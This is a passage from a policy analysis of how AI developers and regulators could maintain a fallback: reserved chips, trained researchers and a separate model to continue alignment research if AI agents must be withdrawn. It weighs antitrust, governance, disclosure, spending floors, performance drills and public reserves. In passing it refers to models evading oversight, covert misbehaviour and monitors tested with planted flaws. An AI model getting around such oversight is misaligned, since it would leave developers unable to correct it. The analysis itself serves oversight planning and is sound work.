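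In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He later wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies in general were not giving full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The assignments also leave out fallback capacity. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will study covert misbehaviour, training runs, monitoring and alignment tests. OpenAI has not asked any of them to find out how much alignment research it could do without its main agents.

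### Anthropic's delay in late 2026

The second step, coordination between companies, has made less progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation at the end of November and said that in the meantime Anthropic was voluntarily delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Hours after Amodei's proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

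Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month. METR's team might be able to confirm the dates, which would answer part of the objection. But Anthropic has set no penalty for starting early.

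The delay is still relevant to a fallback because Anthropic moved staff to safety work. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had left capabilities work for safety, monitoring and related teams, and that more than 100 others were following. The fallback team in the worked case is about that size, so a large developer can find enough people when its leaders want to. It is less clear how many of them could do alignment research, or do it without AI.

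Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. In a fallback drill, alignment researchers would instead give up the newest model for two weeks while other teams kept using it.

### Would antitrust law allow an agreement?

Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between developers are "legally challenging" and need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally treat competitors' agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever the justification. They judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

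If several developers agreed to reserve chips that could have served customers, the agreement could look like a limit on output, and prices might rise.

A safety motive might not excuse an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

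Developers could reduce the legal risk by each making their own public pledge without agreeing it with the others. An independent body could set a standard for readiness, inspect each company confidentially and publish only whether it passed, so that rivals never exchanged release dates or plans for their chips. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, although a favourable answer would not stop private lawsuits.

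US law is more lenient toward joint research. Companies that notify the government of a research venture can limit the damages they would owe, and courts have to weigh the venture's benefits. Five developers might use this route to split the $1.5 billion annual cost of a separately trained model, paying $300 million each.

Antitrust law is a poor excuse for having no fallback at all, because a developer doesn't need its rivals' permission to reserve its own chips or train its own staff.

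### Putting the fallback out of managers' reach

A developer could pay for the reserved compute in advance and let an outside trustee control it. At $2.50 an hour, 100 million accelerator-hours a year for three years would cost $750 million. The trustee would let the developer run interruptible work on the chips and would take the chips back for drills or a withdrawal. Paying for the second and third years early would cost about $38 million in interest at 5%, a small amount compared with the standing cost.

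This would protect the chips in a budget crisis like the one in which California cut its mobile hospitals, but it would not force the developer to withdraw its agents and use the chips. The trustee could agree to release the chips early if its contract allowed changes. The cloud company could also fail to deliver, and some suppliers have a conflict of interest. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell computing capacity to Anthropic and own stakes in it. A fixed number of hours would also cover a smaller share of the research each year unless the developer kept buying more.

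Ring-fencing the budget would be simpler. The board could forbid managers to move the fallback's money or staff without the board's consent. Anthropic already requires approval from its board and trust for certain decisions about risk, so it could require the same approval for cuts to a fallback.

The directors could still vote for a cut, and Anthropic's founders could use their voting majority to press them to. Requiring the trust's consent would make a cut harder. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. A body with formal powers may also give way under pressure, as OpenAI's board did when it reversed Altman's firing within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

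Publishing drill results would make a cut much harder to hide, though it would not prevent one. A company could still weaken the tests by choosing easy tasks or ending the evaluator's access. If half-yearly results stopped appearing, outsiders would have good reason to suspect a failure. A listed company could also include the results in its annual report. It would then risk legal action if it lied about a drill, but the risk would be much lower if it abandoned a plan for future drills.

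Researchers are the hardest part of the fallback to protect, because they can resign. The developer could give a trustee $300,000 a year for each of the 150 researchers in the worked case, and the trustee would pay each researcher after they complete the year's drills. This would add $45 million a year to the standing cost, and a rival could still hire the researchers away by offering more.

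## Could regulation protect it?

A law could make every large developer keep a fallback, so that none could gain on its rivals by cutting its own. None of the main AI laws does this yet. They mostly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks and follow their own plan, but each developer can decide whether its plan includes a fallback.

### What existing laws require

The European Union comes closest to regulating resources. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter requires a company's management to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information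 and computing power.

A regulator could argue that a developer has not met this standard if its safety research would collapse without its AI agents. But the measure sets no amount, and the developer could reply that monitoring was a better use of the money. The code is voluntary, so a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Because the Act mainly governs models on the European market, it may not cover an agent that a company uses only for its own research.

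The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of the $33.2 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, enough to fund the fallback in the worked case for more than four years.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal research more clearly. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a safety framework. As Chan and colleagues note, the framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework does not have to provide for a replacement for those models.

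If a developer did put a fallback in its framework, SB 53 would make that voluntary promise a legal duty, but a weak one. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, while dropping the fallback would save $225 million a year. The developer could also drop it lawfully by amending the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor can check whether a developer has kept its promises, but has no fallback commitment to audit if the developer never made one. Such laws also give developers a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is easier to comply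 with.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A board committee could decide to protect a fallback, but no court could require it to, because the accord is voluntary.

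### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a federal version of these rules. A developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, how it responds to serious incidents and how its managers make sure the framework is followed. The bill's list of required contents doesn't include reserved compute, staff or a fallback. However, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements that address "at a minimum" everything on the list, which may leave room to add them.

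The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. It would therefore have a reason to recommend a fallback where it saw a need for one.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office puts the ordinary penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million, enough to deter it from secretly dropping the fallback if it thought the chance of being caught was above about 62%. But under the bill, as under SB 53, a developer could change its framework first and publish a justification up to 30 days later.

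The bill's emergency powers matter more for a fallback. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's internal use of it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90, renewable on a new finding. If the company's alignment researchers relied on that model, the order would force them to work without it.

A government might hesitate to issue such an order if it would also stop the research needed to fix the problem. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bills that would require testing before release or the ability to shut down the most powerful systems. These requirements also would not give the developer anyone to continue the research after a shutdown.

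Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote as part of a larger package.

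Then Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. It would override only less strict state laws, whereas the July version would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Under her version, California could probably require audits of fallbacks even if Congress did not. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

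### Four ways to write a rule

The table shows how four kinds of rule might apply to a developer with a $15 billion research budget. The numbers are illustrative.

| Design | What the rule would require |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the size of the fallback and the results of its drills |
| Spending floor | Spend at least 1.5% of the research budget, or $225 million, on a fallback |
| Performance test | Sustain half of normal alignment research for 45 days without the main AI system |
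| Public reserve | Pay a levy towards chips and staff that a public body controls |

The 45 days match the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. A developer that passed the test could keep its alignment research going for at least that long if the government suspended its main model.

### Disclosure

Pistillo and colleagues propose a federal standard for reporting how far companies have handed off research to AI. Each company would report how many planted flaws get past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers, how long people take to fix a flagged problem, and how much compute agents can use without permission. It would also list the decisions it reserves for people and report how often those people reject deliberately flawed proposals.

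These numbers would help a regulator estimate how likely a developer is to notice that it needs to withdraw its agents. They would not show what the developer could do next, because none of the proposed measures covers fallback capacity. A regulator could add three measures to the same report: how many hours the developer took to reclaim its reserved chips, how many researchers had recently worked without agents, and how much work they finished in the last drill.

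Chan and colleagues suggest 14 measures, including figures on staff and compute, and experiments that compare people working alone, agents working alone and the two together. Running such an experiment on alignment tasks would test coverage on a small scale.

Regulators using broader measures could miss cuts to a fallback. Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute as a share of all research spending. If a company spent $15 billion on compute and $3 billion on everything else, compute's share would be 83.3%. Cutting all 150 fallback researchers, at $1.5 million each, would raise it to 84.4%, a change too small for a regulator to interpret.

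Companies would resist publishing some of these figures. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect such data confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could also hide a developer that neglects its fallback. If four equally large developers each put 2% of their research compute into a fallback and a fifth put in nothing, the industry average would still be 1.6%. The regulator would therefore need each company's figure, even if the public saw only the average.

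Disclosure costs developers little and leaves them free to decide how to build a fallback. It is also the form of regulation most likely to become law soon. Pistillo and colleagues report that a California state agency recommended in November 2026 that the state require companies to report how automated their research is. But a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that it has no fallback, so the rule changes its behaviour only if customers, investors or officials then pressure it.

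### A spending floor

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. A developer with a $15 billion budget would spend at least $5 billion on safety, compared with $900 million at Anthropic's 6% share.

A law based on their proposal would provide more than enough money for a fallback, but it wouldn't ensure that any of it paid for one. The developer might not even have to spend more on safety. It could meet the floor by relabelling work it already does:

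| Existing work | Cost ($m) | Why it might count as safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and other safety research | 900 | It is safety research |
| Training models not to cheat on coding tasks | 1,500 | Agents become more honest |
| Training models to follow instructions | 1,200 | Models do what users intend |
| Testing models before release | 800 | Some tests look for dangerous abilities |
| Protecting models from theft | 600 | A thief could misuse them |
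| Total | 5,000 | |

These costs are invented, but an auditor would struggle to reject them because every label is defensible. The developer could also shrink the budget on which the law bases the floor. If it moved $3 billion of research into "product engineering", its official research budget would fall to $12 billion and the required third to $4 billion. It could also charge its safety teams $5 an hour for chips that cost $2.50, which would double its recorded spending on safety compute without adding a single experiment.

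Companies have relabelled other expenses as research when the reward was large enough. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a policy that gave firms large tax cuts if their research spending passed a threshold. They estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending those firms reported. AI developers would be avoiding a legal penalty instead of seeking a tax cut, but the temptation is similar.

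A narrower spending floor is harder to game. A law that required the developer to spend 1.5% of its budget on fallback capacity alone could count only spending on chips the company can reclaim within a day, researchers who regularly work without agents, and a second AI system that is ready to run. An inspector could check each of these. But the developer could still meet the floor with weak researchers and old chips, and managers might treat the legal minimum as the most they should spend.

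The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a rule that would take effect only when AI research became dangerous enough. The government would decide which kinds of automated research posed severe risks and set a threshold for each. It would encourage any developer that passed a threshold to move chips and researchers out of that work and into making AI safer, making society more resilient or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

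This could easily pay for a fallback. At Anthropic's 12% share, AI-driven research would take $1.8 billion of a $15 billion budget. Moving a quarter of that would free $450 million, twice the cost of the fallback in the worked case. But under IFP's proposal, a developer could use all the freed chips to serve paying customers, which it might prefer anyway. To protect a fallback, the rule would have to direct part of the compute to safety.

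Timing is also difficult because a developer can move chips in a day but needs months to train researchers. If the threshold were AI leading 25% of a company's research, a company that waited until then to start building its team would be too late. Claude passed that level at Anthropic within six months of leading less than 1%. Managers could also delay reaching the threshold by having people approve a few more steps, so that the AI counted as "collaborating" on the work instead of "leading" it.

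### A performance test

A performance test checks whether alignment research continues when the main AI system is gone. This avoids most arguments about labels, because the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer spent. Capacity markets and bank liquidity rules also require a result in an emergency, though megawatts and cash are easier to count than research.

Pistillo and colleagues cite American precedents for testing people with planted problems. Airport security officials project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests probably overstate how well people do in ordinary work, because they behave differently when they suspect a test.

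The easiest way to cheat would be to choose easy tasks. Suppose that without its main agents a team can do 80% of its normal amount of routine work, such as repeating a known experiment, but only 20% of its normal amount of open-ended work, such as looking for a new kind of deception. If 30% of its real research is routine, its true coverage is

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%

and it should fail a test that requires 50%. But if the company fills 90% of the test with routine tasks, the team scores 74% and passes comfortably.

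An outside evaluator could prevent this by drawing tasks at random from the projects the company worked on in the previous year, in the same proportions. Some tasks should include planted flaws the team has not seen. The company would still have an incentive to start many small, routine projects to make them more likely to be drawn, so the evaluator should weight projects by the staff time and compute they used.

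The company could also lower the baseline for the evaluator's comparison. If it normally produces 100 units of research but slows down to 70 in the months used for comparison, a fallback that produces 38 units appears to sustain 54% of normal output rather than 38%. If the evaluator compared the drill with a whole year of research, the company would have to slow down for much longer to get the same effect. The evaluator would also have to stop the company from quietly lending engineers from other departments to the team or saving up nearly finished results for the drill.

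Even an honest test would be imprecise. If a team finished 12 of the 20 projects it would normally finish, its measured coverage would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78%. A regulator should look at several drills before imposing a large penalty. One bad result could instead trigger another test within a month.

The drills would cost less than the fallback itself. A developer that spends $900 million a year on alignment research spends about $111 million in 45 days. If its fallback sustained 60% of the work, 45 days of drills would lose about $44 million worth of research. Testing a randomly chosen fifth of the teams would reduce the loss to about $9 million, but the result would be less certain, and the tested teams might get help from colleagues who still had their agents.

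A performance test is the best of the four designs for protecting people's skills, because a company can't buy those skills the week before the test. But nobody has run one on alignment research, so a regulator does not know what level to require. The regulator could start with unpenalised trials and publish the results before setting a minimum. In the meantime, a narrow spending floor could protect the chips.

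### A publicly funded reserve

The argument for public money is that the public gets most of the fallback's benefit. At a 1% annual chance of withdrawal, the fallback in the worked case costs the developer $165 million a year more than it is worth to them, so a subsidy of that size would be just enough for the developer to keep it.

A government could instead build one reserve for several developers. If four developers each have an independent 5% chance of a withdrawal in a given year, there is about an 18.5% chance that at least one will need the reserve that year and only a 1.4% chance that two or more will. Sharing a $225 million reserve would cost each developer about $56 million.

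The chances are probably not independent, however. Developers use similar training methods and their models tend to make similar mistakes, so a flaw discovered at one company could make the others doubt their own agents. The shared reserve would then run short when society most needed it.

Chips are the easiest part to share. California's SB 53 already provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, though for general research and not as an emergency reserve. A separately developed AI system could also serve several companies. Public researchers would be less useful, because they would not know each company's code, and companies would hesitate to let outsiders learn their secrets. It would be sensible for the public to fund the chips and the separate AI system, and for each developer to keep its own researchers.

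A reserve paid for out of general taxation could lose its funding, as California's mobile hospitals did. A levy on developers' research spending would be safer, because legislators would find it harder to spend the money elsewhere. But if government officials decided who could use the reserve, a developer might delay asking for help, since the request would reveal that it no longer trusted its agents.

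### Would a rule crush smaller developers?

A fixed requirement would protect the fallback, but it could take up most of a smaller developer's budget. The FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. A company that just meets the spending threshold averages $333 million a year, and the fallback in the worked case would take two-thirds of that. A 1.5% floor would cost the company only $5 million, but that would cover the net cost of ten researchers and leave nothing for chips.

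It would be better to start with the biggest companies. The FRONTIER Act already matches duties to a developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* explains. Its "very large" tier covers companies with at least $10 billion in development spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, which would include Anthropic. A company at the bottom of that tier would pay about $50 million a year under a 1.5% floor.

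Smaller companies could use a shared reserve. Exempting them completely is risky, because a small developer might build a dangerous system cheaply. But such a company probably has fewer agents doing its research, so it would have fewer to replace.

### Would technology overtake the rules?

Parts of the FRONTIER Act could quickly become outdated. The version before the US House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶ threshold for training compute but not lower it. If better methods allowed a company to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, the regulator could not extend the law to cover it. Changes to the thresholds would also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication, which is a long time given how fast agents are taking over research.

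A performance test would stay useful longer than a fixed number of chips or staff, because the amount of research the fallback has to sustain would grow with the developer's own. But if agents became 30 times faster than people, no human team could sustain half of the research they did. A 50% test would then in effect limit how much research the developer could automate, unless it kept a second AI system that could meet the test.

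Some people would welcome that limit, but lawmakers should adopt it knowingly. They could let the required level fall as agents improved, provided the fallback could still investigate the fault, recheck old results and test a replacement. Those jobs are a better basis for a lasting rule than a percentage of a rapidly growing total.

### Could a government enforce it?

Checking a fallback requires people who understand AI research, and governments have few of them. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. That is little more than a third of the cost of one fallback. If the centre assigned ten experts to each of five developers, at $1.5 million per expert, it would spend $75 million on checking fallbacks alone.

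Private evaluators could do much of the work at the developers' expense. The FRONTIER Act would give independent verification organisations access to a company's unredacted records at any time. This would prevent a repeat of METR's assessment of Anthropic, where a planned check of safety compute was dropped. Pistillo and colleagues note that California approved a law on such organisations in September 2026.

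But a company that pays its own inspector may expect a lenient inspection. The FRONTIER Act bans financial ties between developers and auditors, requires IVOs to disclose their funding, and would have Congress's auditor report on their independence every year. A regulator could go further by choosing the evaluator itself and billing the developer.

Officials would also have to act on a failed test, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did not do in time. A rule that automatically stopped new training runs after repeated failures would depend less on officials' willingness to act, but companies would lobby harder against it.

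### What if other countries have no such rule?

The earlier contest for a $100 billion prize suggests that a national rule's effect on who wins depends on how many of the rivals it covers. Developers often argue that such a rule would let foreign rivals win. Suppose two American developers and one foreign developer are equally strong. Without a rule, all three cut their fallbacks and each has a 33.3% chance of winning. If a law makes the two American developers keep fallbacks that take 2% of their effort, each American developer's chance falls to 0.98/2.96, or 33.1%.

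Each American company loses about $0.23 billion in expected winnings but keeps a fallback worth $0.3 billion, so both are slightly better off with the law. If there were only one American developer and one equally strong foreign rival, the same law would cost the American company $0.5 billion and leave it worse off.

A larger prize strengthens the companies' objection. With $1 trillion at stake, each of the two American developers would lose about $2.3 billion, far more than a fallback is worth to it. The public would still gain, since each fallback was worth $15 billion a year to society in that example. But a government that feared losing a military advantage might not accept even a slightly higher chance of a foreign company winning.

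A rule can also reach beyond a country's borders. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, and the FRONTIER Act covers any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce. A regulator could require developers to complete a successful drill before selling in its market. That would have little effect on developers that don't sell there, including government laboratories that have no commercial products.

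One of IFP's criteria for new policies is that they should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. It recommends keeping the American lead through tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, developing shared guidelines through talks with China, and building a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify. Verification technology could eventually help countries confirm that reserved chips were available. It would be much less useful for confirming that a foreign laboratory's researchers could work without their agents, because inspectors would have to watch them do it.
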